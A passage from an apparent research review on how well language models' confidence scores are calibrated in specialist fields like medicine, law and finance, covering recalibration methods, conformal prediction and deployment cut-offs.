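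There is less evidence for engineering. AA-Omniscience provides only abstention data for science, engineering and mathematics combined. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) provides only accuracy for 72 graduate-level fields, with 50 questions each. The average accuracy of the open model gpt-oss ranged from 21% in aquaculture to 77% in mathematics. A model whose confidence didn't adjust to such differences would be much better calibrated in some fields than in others, but accuracy alone can't show whether it adjusts. There is slightly more evidence for biology, where Xu and colleagues measured calibration on a very small set of expert questions.

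### Four fields with one measure

The most direct comparison of fields comes from Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*. Their benchmark contains 307,900 decisions in Chinese, covering general material, medicine, law and finance. In each decision, a model judges a statement true or false, picks a category or gives a rating. The table shows accuracy and ECE, both in percent, for four comparison models, whose results Yan and Guo took from an earlier paper. Bold marks each model's worst calibration.

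| Model | General | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 32.95, ECE 43.68 | 53.88, ECE 28.71 | 31.53, ECE 44.82 | 38.11, **ECE 49.12** |
| Open-Jev | 52.33, ECE 10.54 | 73.08, ECE 2.88 | 44.07, **ECE 23.15** | 48.11, ECE 10.19 |
| Laya Multilingual | 40.22, ECE 23.04 | 24.55, **ECE 43.05** | 34.72, ECE 31.49 | 38.31, ECE 26.18 |
| Jev | 68.35, **ECE 11.45** | 84.29, ECE 5.70 | 68.35, ECE 8.03 | 78.39, ECE 2.98 |

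Each field is the worst calibrated for one of the four models, so no field here is hard for every model to be calibrated in. For three of the models, the worst calibrated field is also the least accurate or tied for least accurate, which fits the idea that confidence adjusts too little to difficulty. Jev is equally accurate on general material and law but slightly better calibrated on law, which is a further small piece of evidence against the view that specialist content by itself harms calibration.

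Yan and Guo's own models, trained on 13 million decisions from the same four fields, did much better. The ECE of the 4-billion-parameter version ranged from 0.25% in medicine to 2.91% on general material. However, the smallest model's good overall score can mislead.

### When errors in different fields cancel out

Suppose a model answers 100 law questions and 100 cardiology questions, all with 80% confidence. It gets 65 of the law questions and 95 of the cardiology questions right. Overall, it gets 160 of 200 right, or 80%, so its overconfidence and ECE are both zero. But it is overconfident by 15 points in law and underconfident by 15 points in cardiology.

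ECE misses these errors only because all the answers have the same confidence. If the model had stated 90% confidence in law and got 75 answers right, and stated 70% in cardiology and got 85 right, its overall overconfidence would still be zero, but the answers would fall into different bins and the ECE would be 0.15. Calculating ECE for each field and then averaging gives 0.15 in both versions.

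Pooling can also make discrimination look better than it is. Suppose the model instead states 65% confidence on every law question and 95% on every cardiology question, and that these match its accuracy in each field. Its AUROC within each field is 0.50, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so a law firm couldn't use it to decide which answers to check. The AUROC for the two fields together is 0.73, because most of the mistakes are in law, where confidence is lower.

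The result for Yan and Guo's 0.8-billion-parameter model was similar to the first example. It was overconfident on general material, so they made all its probabilities less extreme by the same rule. The table shows its ECE before and after this adjustment.

| Field | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions together | 1.07% | 0.28% |
| General | 3.03% | 1.69% |
| Medicine | 0.17% | 1.13% |
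| Law | 5.70% | 4.03% |
| Finance | 1.50% | 3.06% |

After the change, the model was still overconfident by 1.4 points on general material, but it had become underconfident by 1.1 points in medicine and 2.0 in finance. These errors largely canceled out when the fields were combined, so the overall ECE was lower than the error in any of the four fields. A bank that chose the adjusted version because of that overall ECE would have doubled the error on its finance questions.

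## Which confidence signals and which kinds of model hold up on expert questions?

A measure of model confidence that works on trivia may fail on graduate-level science. In the largest comparison so far, Müller and colleagues tested up to 20 open models on seven sets of questions, ranging from factual recall (MMLU and SciQ) to graduate-level problems (GPQA) and college-level science calculations (SciBench).

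In the first part of the study, each model chose an option letter and the researchers recorded that letter's token probability. In the second, twelve models wrote 685,000 long answers, which averaged 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems and 2,403 on GPQA. The researchers scored these answers by verbalized confidence, P(True), claim-conditioned probability, and answer consistency over ten samples.

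Claim-conditioned probability used the most likely alternatives to each token in the answer. A separate program sorted these into those that kept the meaning and those that contradicted it. The token's score was the first group's share of the probability, and the answer's score was the product of its token scores.

Only answer consistency stayed well calibrated. When asked for their confidence, the chat models stated a few high values that did not correlate with accuracy, although OpenAI's gpt-oss reasoning models did slightly better on GPQA and SciBench. P(True) was usually close to 1. Claim-conditioned probability shrank towards zero because it multiplies thousands of token scores. Even if every token scored 0.999, an answer of 2,403 tokens would score only 0.09.

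### Near-certain scores that still rank answers

Token probabilities in the first part were worse calibrated on GPQA than on MMLU. They were also much worse calibrated on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K's school arithmetic, so the poorer calibration isn't specific to expert knowledge. Many of the chat models put nearly all their probability on one option, whatever the question. Mistral's models were the main exception.

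Once confidence scores collapse like this, expected calibration error (ECE) mostly measures accuracy. Suppose a model gives 99% to its chosen option every time, so its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones on any test. If it gets 90% of MMLU and 50% of GPQA right, its ECE is 0.09 on MMLU, which looks respectable, but 0.49 on GPQA.

Confidence scores can all be close to 1 and still tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The argument by Müller and colleagues that no later adjustment can fix collapsed scores therefore holds when the scores are identical, but not always when they are only close. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on 1,552 questions from the exam that Spanish doctors take to enter specialist training. Google's Gemma-3-27B, which Müller and colleagues also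 tested, was badly overconfident, averaging about 99% token probability but getting 75.8% of the questions right. Its AUROC was still about 0.80 because its scores tended to be slightly lower when it was wrong.

A hospital could use such scores by fitting a recalibration rule or setting a very high cut-off. On the exam itself, leaving uncertain questions blank wouldn't have helped. A right answer earns three points and a wrong one loses one, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. Even the tenth of answers that each model was least sure of were right 30% to 45% of the time. Withholding uncertain answers could help in a hospital, where a mistake is far worse than a referral to a doctor.

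### How strong is the case for answer consistency?

Answer consistency may have done well on multiple-choice questions partly because of how Müller and colleagues scored it. They had the models judge each of the four options separately, ten times, instead of picking one, and measured how often the yes-or-no verdicts agreed.

Scoring the verdict on each option separately makes repeated mistakes look less serious. Suppose a model chooses the same option every time it is asked a given four-option question, so its consistency is 100%. When that option is wrong, the model wrongly accepts one option and wrongly rejects another, but it correctly rejects the other two, so half of its verdicts are right. If it answers half the questions correctly, 75% of its verdicts are right, and it looks overconfident by 25 points instead of 50.

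Yes-or-no verdicts also inflate the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which the study uses to compare methods. If nine of ten verdicts are yes, each yes gets a confidence of 0.9 and the no gets 0.1. Exactly one of the two answers is right, so accuracy at 0.1 is always one minus accuracy at 0.9, and the lower half of the calibration plot mirrors the upper half.

If the majority were right 75% of the time whether the split was six to four or ten to nothing, its size would carry no information, but the correlation across the whole plot would still be about 0.90. Müller and colleagues also report that confidence was close to accuracy in the plots, which mirroring alone can't produce. Still, the evidence is stronger on the arithmetic sets and SciBench, where the models had to produce a number and neither problem arises. Consistency was well calibrated there too.

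The clearest contrary result is on MedXpertQA's specialist questions, where consistency had an AUROC of only 0.522. She et al. attribute this to their model giving the same wrong answer in every sample, but they don't report how often the wrong answers agreed. An AUROC near 0.5 would also result if right and wrong answers both varied a lot.

Several differences could reconcile the two studies:

- The scoring differs. If a model gave the same answer every time and got 14.8% of MedXpertQA right, it would be overconfident by 85 points. Müller's method would put the figure at only 17 points, because a model that picks one wrong option out of ten still correctly rejects eight others.
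- So does the measure. Müller and colleagues assess calibration, while She and colleagues report only AUROC.
- The MedXpertQA result comes from one model, five samples per question and only about 30 right answers. The true AUROC could be above 0.6.
- Mistakes in a calculation can lead to many different numbers, so they tend to reduce agreement. A model that lacks a medical fact may fall back on the same plausible diagnosis each time. In earlier tests on GPT-3.5, consistency was likewise much more informative on arithmetic than on law.

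The last explanation matters most in practice because, if it is correct, consistency would be least reliable on questions that depend on a specialist fact. Scoring whole answers to GPQA and MedXpertQA in the same way, with the same models, would help test it.

Unanimous answers to medical licensing questions can still be wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that among MedQA questions with unanimous answers, the error rate was 14.3% in cardiology (6 of 42 questions) and 17.2% in hematology (5 of 29). With so few questions, the difference between the specialties means little, but anyone who treated unanimity as certainty would have been overconfident by about 15 percentage points in both.

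### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning affects answer consistency and token probability differently. If a model answers with a single letter and no reasoning, the two signals measure almost the same thing, because an option with 90% probability appears in about 90% of samples. If the model reasons first, its samples can reach an answer through different reasoning, which makes their agreement more informative. Token probability can become less informative, because once the reasoning has concluded that the answer is B, the model is almost certain to output B, whether or not B is correct.

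*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found this pattern in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning improved the calibration of consistency in all 16 combinations of model and question set, and worsened the calibration of token probability in most of them. Token probability had the lowest ECE in 13 of the 16 without reasoning, but consistency had the lowest with reasoning. Even then, the error can remain very large. On MMMU-Pro's image questions, reasoning cut the ECE of consistency from 0.752 to 0.542 for Gemma3-4B, a small model.

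Reasoning models also differ from one another. In tests by Müller and colleagues, gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral committed to one option early, and their token probabilities concentrated on that option. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options before answering. Their probabilities stayed more spread out, and they were calibrated about as well as their base models, or better.

Müller and colleagues suspect that the providers' training methods explain the split. One of the DeepSeek models is built on Meta's Llama, which fits that view, but nobody outside the companies can check the training. The evidence on Magistral is weaker. Its reasoning almost never finished within the limit, so the researchers cut it off and added an instruction to answer. That could itself have pushed the probability onto one option.

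Letting a model reason for longer may make its calibration worse. The best-known evidence is Lacombe and colleagues' test of how well models predict experts' confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overestimate for climate statements rose from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% with a limit of 384 reasoning tokens. For the evidence that substances cause cancer, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a limit of 320.

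These limits are short compared with the reasoning in Müller's study, where reasoning models averaged 4,194 tokens on GPQA, more than ten times as many. Gemini's accuracy on the climate labels fell from 41.7% without reasoning to 35.7% at 768 tokens, but returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The climate study therefore gives good evidence that a little reasoning can do harm on this task, but less evidence that the harm keeps growing with more reasoning.

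The results from 2026 are mixed:

- *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that reasoning inflates the confidence a model states.
- *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) had models estimate quantities such as health statistics and give ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. More reasoning effort brought no consistent improvement in the estimates. No model's ranges contained the truth more than 44% of the time at any level of effort, and models without reasoning were about as overconfident.
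- *TRAPSBench* (2026) used video questions that nobody could answer from the video. Reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash better at recognizing them, by 4 to 13 points. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro less room to reason barely changed its calibration score.

Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence tracked accuracy more closely in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. The reasoning models also used more of the scale, with 61.1% of their scores at multiples of five, compared with 91.4% for the chat models. But the two groups differ in more than reasoning, and most of the questions were general. On MedXpertQA, the best of five large recent models had an AUROC of only 0.614 for stated confidence.

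### Do models trained on medicine know their limits better?

Two studies each compare a medical model with the general model it came from. Medical training increased overconfidence in one pair and slightly reduced it in the other, and neither study found that it made confidence a better indicator of mistakes.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version given further training on medical text. Both models performed two tasks on terms taken from patient records:

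| Task | Chance level | General model | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right definition from five | 20% | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Decide whether a term is jargon that a layperson wouldn't understand | 50% | 58.8% | 53.1% |

UltraMedical was more overconfident on both tasks. On the second task, it was wrong about 368 terms that the general model got right, and 367 of these were ordinary terms that it labeled as jargon, such as "elevated" and "vaccination". The general model made the opposite mistake, labeling jargon as ordinary. When only one model was wrong, UltraMedical's average lead for its wrong answer was equivalent to about 95% confidence, compared with 84% for the general model.

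The researchers traced UltraMedical's bias to a few internal components that favored the "jargon" label. Adjusting the weights of the model's components raised its accuracy on that task to 56.1%, which suggests the training exaggerated an existing tendency more than it erased knowledge.

This is only weak evidence about clinical questions. The second task mostly tests how well a model estimates what laypeople know, and a medical model could do that badly while being well calibrated about diseases. The study also couldn't separate the effect of the medical text from other differences in training.

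The Spanish exam is closer to medical practice. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues compared Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma-27B, its medical version, on the same 1,552 questions. MedGemma's ECE was 0.026 lower and its AUROC was almost identical, but its accuracy was 2.3 points lower (73.5% against 75.8%). Its mean confidence was 4.7 points lower, so its overconfidence was 2.4 points lower, which accounts for nearly all the improvement in ECE. Subtracting five points from each of Gemma's confidence scores would have reduced overconfidence by more, with no loss of accuracy.

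The loss of accuracy may not be general. On the 2025 exam, held after both models were released, the two were about equally accurate, and MedGemma's ECE was 0.059 lower. That exam had only 194 scored questions, too few to be sure.

Medical training also made no clear difference to how sound the models' reasons were. The researchers asked all four models to explain why each option was right or wrong, on questions for which doctors had published explanations. Depending on the model, 13% to 38% of right answers rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound reason, with rates of 13% for Gemma and 15% for MedGemma. The models were no less confident in these answers than in others, so high confidence in an answer doesn't show that the explanation is sound. A language model graded the reasons, and no doctor checked its grades, which included some clear errors, so the true rates may be lower.

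### Small models and the choice of signal

A more accurate model doesn't necessarily give more informative confidence scores. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tested five models, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral to GPT-4.1, on TruthfulQA, MMLU and MedMCQA. The models answered without seeing any options, and gpt-oss-120B marked the answers.

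The researchers compared nine signals. For several of them, the model first writes four candidate answers. In "select", the model picks the best candidate, and the probability of that choice is its confidence. In "select and check", the model picks a candidate, and a second prompt asks whether that candidate is a good answer. The score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability the model gave to "none of the above". The table shows the AUROC of four signals, averaged over the five models from the published results.

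| Signal | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Average token probability | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Select | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Select and check | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Even with the signal held fixed, none of the four became clearly less informative on the medical questions, although accuracy fell sharply. GPT-4.1's best accuracy, for example, fell from 73.6% on TruthfulQA to 45.1% on MedMCQA.

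The medical result may be inflated, though. Exam questions often ask "which of the following" is true, and no one can answer that without the options. A model could get a good AUROC partly by being less confident on those questions.

The best signal depended on both the model and the questions. Across the fifteen combinations of model and question set, five different signals came first at least once. For gpt-oss-120B, P(True) was no better than chance on any of the three sets, which fits the collapse that Müller and colleagues found in that family. But the total probability of the same model's answer, which involves no self-assessment, had an AUROC of 0.74 on MedMCQA. For Qwen3.5-9B on TruthfulQA, P(True) did better, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.57 for total probability. A hospital that tested only one signal could therefore reject a model that had another usable one.

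Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that small models can judge their own answers about as well as large ones. Ministral's best AUROC on MedMCQA was 0.74, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4.1. But more than 80% of Ministral's answers were wrong, compared with 55% of GPT-4.1's, so a clinic that used Ministral would have to send far more questions to a doctor to keep mistakes rare.

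## Can calibration learned on general questions be carried over to a specialist field?

Specialists are expensive to hire, while thousands of trivia and exam questions with known answers are free. A hospital could save a good deal of money by correcting a model's confidence on general questions, if the correction also held in cardiology. It could fit a rule that adjusts the model's confidence scores afterwards, or train the model to give better scores. A rule works in a new field only if the model is miscalibrated there in much the same way. Training has carried over to new fields more successfully, but not consistently.

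### Fitting a rule to the scores

The simplest rule for token probabilities is temperature scaling. A model gives each option $i$ a raw score $z_i$ and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a single number $T$ first:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The probabilities move closer together when $T$ is above 1 and further apart when it is below 1. For example, a $T$ of about 1.58 turns probabilities of 90% and 10% into 80% and 20%. The researcher picks the $T$ that gives the right answers the highest probability on questions whose answers are known. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer image-recognition network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

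A chatbot that states "90%" supplies no option scores to divide. In that case, one can fit a rising curve from raw confidence to observed accuracy. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b,$$

where $p$ is the raw confidence and $q$ the corrected one. Isotonic regression allows any staircase that never goes down. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, compared these methods on how confident a model's wording sounds to a reader, and Platt scaling consistently came out ahead.

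These adjustments do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. A strictly rising curve never changes the order of the confidence scores, so AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression can alter the ranking slightly because its flat steps create ties, and temperature scaling can reorder answers to different questions when there are more than two options. For example, at a $T$ of 2, an answer at 60% whose three rivals share the rest equally falls to 41%, while an answer at 55% with a single rival at 45% falls only to 53%. In practice, the ranking hardly changes. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted two-parameter curves to forecasts in three collections of biological data. Resolution, a measure of how much the real outcomes differ between high and low forecasts, changed by at most 0.004.

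### A borrowed rule

Suppose a model's answers at 90% confidence are right 80% of the time on general questions but only 50% of the time in a specialist field. A calibration rule fitted to the general questions maps 90% to 80%. In the specialist field, this cuts the gap between confidence and accuracy from 40 points to 30. Most of the overconfidence remains, and users may trust the scores more because they are described as calibrated.

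The same rule can also make calibration worse. If the specialist answers were right 95% of the time, it would increase underconfidence from 5 points to 15. At this level of confidence, the rule helps only if specialist accuracy is below 85%, halfway between the original confidence score and the adjusted one. Checking this requires some specialist questions. Guo and colleagues state that their methods assume the fitting and test data come from the same distribution.

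A single temperature can fail to improve calibration in a specialist field even when the data used to fit it include that field. This happened in medicine and finance for the smallest model that Yan and Guo trained, which had a fitted temperature of 1.108. The two larger versions needed less correction, with temperatures of 1.075 and 1.025, but calibration improved in all four fields only for the middle-sized one.

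In a parallel case from medical imaging, *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. ECE didn't improve consistently, and confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four settings. A temperature below 1 makes confident predictions more confident whether they are right or wrong, so the second result is less serious than it sounds. But a radiologist who relies on low confidence to catch mistakes would still be worse off.

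### Sets of answers instead of a score

Conformal prediction replaces the confidence score with a set of answers, built to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Testoni and Calixto aimed for 90% on medical questions. Their procedure goes as follows:

1. Take calibration questions with known answers and sample 20 responses to each. If 17 of the 20 choose the right option, the question's score is 1 − 17/20 = 0.15. A high score means that the model seldom chose the right answer.
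2. Sort the scores and find the threshold that 90% of them don't exceed.
3. For a new question, sample 20 responses again and keep every option whose score is within the threshold. With a threshold of 0.65, an option has to appear in at least seven of the 20.

The guarantee depends on how the questions are drawn. If a new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to fall at any position among theirs, so it has about a 90% chance of being within the threshold. This holds even if the model is badly overconfident, because overconfidence also affects the calibration scores and moves the threshold. If the new question comes from a harder source, its score will tend to be higher, and the 90% chance is no longer guaranteed. The rate is also an average across questions, so a method could include the right answer for 97% of routine questions and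 60% of difficult ones and still meet its target overall.

Testoni and Calixto took 320 calibration questions per specialty from the same collection as the test questions, which covered six common specialties.

| Model | Right answer in the set | Range across specialties | Average options in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 83.3–89.7% | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 91.0–96.5% | 1.18 |
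| OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 86.2–92.4% | 1.40 |

Llama-3.1-70B fell short of the target in every specialty. With about 870 test questions, a shortfall of 4.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Testoni and Calixto attribute it to overconfidence and poor generalization from the calibration questions to the test questions. For the reason just given, only poor generalization can be the cause. The two sets must have differed in some way for Llama, but evidently not for DeepSeek-R1, which exceeded the target on the same questions. Llama might have seen more of the calibration questions in training, but the published results aren't enough to confirm this.

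If the guarantee can fail between two halves of one medical collection, it should fail more often between subjects. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, using 16 older open models and 17 MMLU subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, again with a target of 90%. Every model fell well short of the target on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half.

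Their remedy gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble those in the new field. It needs a batch of questions from that field but not their answers, which avoids the expense of obtaining them. Median coverage rose for every model, most where the standard method had done worst, and the sets grew only modestly. But the method judges resemblance by the text of the question, and their theory requires that questions with similar text get similar scores. A cardiology question can read much like one in a general exam yet depend on a fact the model never learned. That may be why a similar weighting was among the corrections that failed on MedXpertQA.

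### Training a model to state its confidence

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on questions from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA. They sampled ten answers to each question from the model and measured how often the majority answer was right at each level of agreement. If majority answers shared by eight of the ten samples were right 35% of the time, the model learned to give such answers with about 35% confidence. Because the models were trained to give their own majority answers, they learned few new facts, and their accuracy barely changed.

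The gains were large on new questions from the same sources. For example, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on arithmetic fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The table shows the results on three tests not used in training: MetaMedQA's medical questions, selected multiple-choice tasks from LegalBench, and TruthfulQA.

| Test | Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| MetaMedQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.54 → 0.71 |
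| LegalBench | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
| LegalBench | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 |

Calibration and AUROC both improved significantly on the medical questions in both models. On the legal questions, calibration clearly improved, but AUROC's gains weren't statistically significant. On TruthfulQA, calibration got worse in both models, probably because Steyvers and colleagues dropped many questions on which all ten samples agreed, which left mostly hard ones. GPT-4.1-mini got between 21% and 49% right on held-out questions from the three training sources, but about 80% on TruthfulQA. A model trained mainly on questions it gets wrong may well be too cautious on easier ones.

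The medical and legal tests were also closer to the training data than they look, because MMLU-Pro includes questions on health and law. Training on a single source allows a stricter test. Training GPT-4.1-mini only on school arithmetic lowered its ECE on MMLU-Pro from 0.61 to 0.08 and raised its AUROC from 0.52 to 0.62. Training it only on trivia lowered its ECE to 0.20 and hardly changed its AUROC.

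The drop in ECE to 0.08 may be weaker evidence than it seems that calibration carries over from school arithmetic to college-level subjects. Much of it could have come from the two sets of questions happening to be about equally hard for the model, which got 21% of the arithmetic questions and 26% of the MMLU-Pro questions right. If it had learned only to say "21%" every time, its ECE on MMLU-Pro would have been 0.05. The rise in AUROC shows that it learned a little more than that. The medical result is harder to explain by similar difficulty, because always stating the average accuracy on the training sources, about 30%, would have given an ECE of nearly 0.4 on MetaMedQA, where the model got 68% right.

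Steyvers and colleagues also asked the models to compare two questions and pick the one they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on single confidence scores didn't reliably improve these comparisons, and training on comparisons didn't improve the scores. Training on both at once worked better. On LegalBench, it lowered Llama's ECE to 0.03 and produced an AUROC of 0.71. Training should therefore include the kind of confidence judgment the model will be asked to make.

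### From mathematics to obscure facts

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tested calibration on questions further from the training material. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, only on mathematics problems. In the main version, the model earned one point for a right answer. On every answer, it also lost the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. For a wrong answer, it lost 0.81 points at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10%.

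On a set of very hard mathematics problems, a smoothed version of ECE fell from 0.632 to 0.177, and AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.902. On SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts, smoothed ECE fell from 0.821 to 0.459, and AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704. The model had never trained on this kind of task, but it became much better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It was still badly overconfident on SimpleQA, with a mean confidence of roughly 50%, while its accuracy stayed at about 6%.

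Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that carries over even where the model lacks the facts, and they point out that their small model's calibration error on SimpleQA is comparable to that of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Matching Gemini is weak evidence of good calibration, though, because Gemini was almost always certain of its answers. It got 54.5% right, so being certain every time would have given it an error of about 0.455, and its actual error was 0.451. Wu and colleagues also don't report how ordinary mathematics training, without the confidence reward, affects SimpleQA. That training alone raised AUROC from 0.715 to 0.786 on the hard mathematics problems, so it may account for some of the gain on SimpleQA as well.

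A second version's good calibration on mathematics did not carry over to SimpleQA. This version took its confidence from the critic, a network that estimates the chance of success during training. Its calibration error on the hard mathematics problems was 0.061, the lowest of any model, but on SimpleQA it was 0.665. Its AUROC on SimpleQA, 0.734, was still slightly better than that of the stated confidence.

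### Confidence read from inside the model

The most negative result comes from *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026). Kale trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to judge whether an answer was right after the model had given it. Kale then trained a second predictor to produce the same judgments from the activity before the model started to answer. Estimating confidence this way takes little compute, because a system can decide to search for documents or call a doctor without first generating an answer.

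Kale tested five open models on three datasets each for factual recall, logic and mathematics. The table gives the average ECE of the second predictor after training on 500 examples.

| Tested on | ECE |
|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.19 |
| Another dataset from the same domain | 0.27 |
| Another domain | 0.56 |

Within a domain, the predictor beat a probe that was trained directly on right and wrong answers and applied before the model responded. Across domains, neither was consistently better, and adding training examples did not steadily improve performance.

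An ECE of 0.56 is worse than the result of stating 50% confidence every time, which would be at most 0.15 because Kale balanced the datasets so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%. Asking the same models for their confidence before they answered gave an ECE between 0.25 and 0.47. One possible cause is that the probes rescale a model's internal activity to fit the training domain, so activity from another domain can fall far outside the expected range and produce extreme scores. That would be a weakness of the probes more than proof that the models have no general sense of their own reliability. Kale doesn't report AUROC for the tests across domains, so the probes' ability to rank right answers above wrong ones may have worsened less than their calibration did.

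Probes can lose some of their ranking ability even within medicine. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook-style medical text and tested them on three other styles. AUROC fell by 0.095 on average, with the largest drop on note-style text.

### Why the results disagree

The results differ partly because some test questions were further from the training data than others. In Kale's study, error grew with each step away from that data, and Wu and colleagues' model remained far more overconfident on facts than on mathematics. The good medical and legal results came after training on a mixture that already included some health and law. A broad training mixture also seems to help in itself, since Steyvers and colleagues found less consistent gains when they trained on one source at a time. In 2022, Kadavath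 and colleagues likewise improved the ranking on school word problems by adding more kinds of task to the training.

Steyvers et al. and Wu et al. retrained the language model, whereas Kale left it unchanged and fitted a small predictor to a few hundred examples. Because the methods also differ, Kale's result does not refute the other two.

In the mathematics study, and for GPT-4.1-mini on TruthfulQA, ranking carried over but calibration didn't. On LegalBench, however, calibration improved far more clearly than ranking. Calibration seems to carry over when the model's accuracy at each level of internal uncertainty is similar in the new field. Ranking requires only that wrong answers look less certain than right ones, but even this requirement fails when a model repeats a mistake it has learned. It probably fails most often on questions as hard and specialized as MedXpertQA's, which none of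 these studies tested.

### What a few labeled specialist questions add

A small set of specialist questions with checked answers fixes the problem in the worked example. The hospital sees that answers given with 90% confidence are right half the time, so it maps 90% to 50%. With Platt scaling, it could keep the slope $a$ at 1 and change only $b$, from −0.81 for general questions to −2.20 for specialist ones. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) argues that a new temperature must be fitted on a small held-out set in every new domain. The hospital can also use the same specialist questions to set the threshold for conformal prediction and to find which confidence signal has the best AUROC in its field, which general data cannot show.

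The recalibration rule should be simple if the set of labeled examples is small. Guo and colleagues tested matrix scaling, which has thousands of adjustable parameters when there are 100 categories. It raised one network's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%, while temperature scaling cut it to 1.3%. With a simpler method, a few hundred labeled examples can improve calibration substantially, and Kale's gains within a domain leveled off at 300 to 400 examples.

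The labeled questions also have to resemble those the model will face. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* notes that its correction can't be used for a new kind of experiment with no past results, and may be invalid if conditions change. A rule that a hospital fits on board-exam questions may also be invalid when doctors ask about real patients.

Correcting a model's confidence scores with labels also can't make them rank right answers above wrong ones if they didn't already. For Qwen2.5-32B on MedXpertQA, the best correction would give every answer a confidence of about 15%, the model's accuracy on that benchmark. The hospital would then know not to use the model unaided on such questions, but a doctor still couldn't use the scores to tell which answers were right.

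## How should calibration be tested before a model is used in a specialist field?

A clinic or law office can use a model's confidence scores to decide which questions the model answers alone, which go to a person, and how much that person should trust the model's answer. A useful test measures how well the scores support those decisions on the questions that the clinic or office receives.

### When the model should answer

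Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer costs $k$ points, and referring the question to a person gains and costs nothing. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it is worth $p - k(1-p)$ points on average. That is positive only when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

If a right answer gains one point and a mistake loses $k$ points, the cut-off is 50% when $k$ is 1, 75% when $k$ is 3, and 90% when $k$ is 9. Referrals usually carry a penalty too, such as the use of a doctor's time. If that penalty is $r$ points, the cut-off falls to $(k-r)/(1+k)$, which is 85% when $k$ is 9 and $r$ is 0.5.

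Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This makes $k$ zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring encourages models to guess, and they want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing admissions of uncertainty. A clinic that chose a model by accuracy alone would also be treating a wrong answer as no worse than "I don't know".

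Suppose a clinic sets a 90% cut-off because, on general questions, 95% of the model's answers above it are right. With $k$ at 9, the clinic expects 100 such answers to score 95 − 9 × 5 = 50 points. But in the clinic's own specialty, only 60% of the answers above the cut-off are right, so 100 of them score 60 − 9 × 40 = −300 points. Referring all 100 questions would have scored zero.

If 60% of its answers are right at every level of confidence, a higher cut-off won't help.

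The average above the cut-off can also hide poor accuracy just above it. The 95 right answers on general questions might include 79 out of 80 at nearly full confidence and 16 out of 20 at just over 90%. Those last 20 answers score 16 − 9 × 4 = −20, so the clinic should have referred them.

### What readers believe

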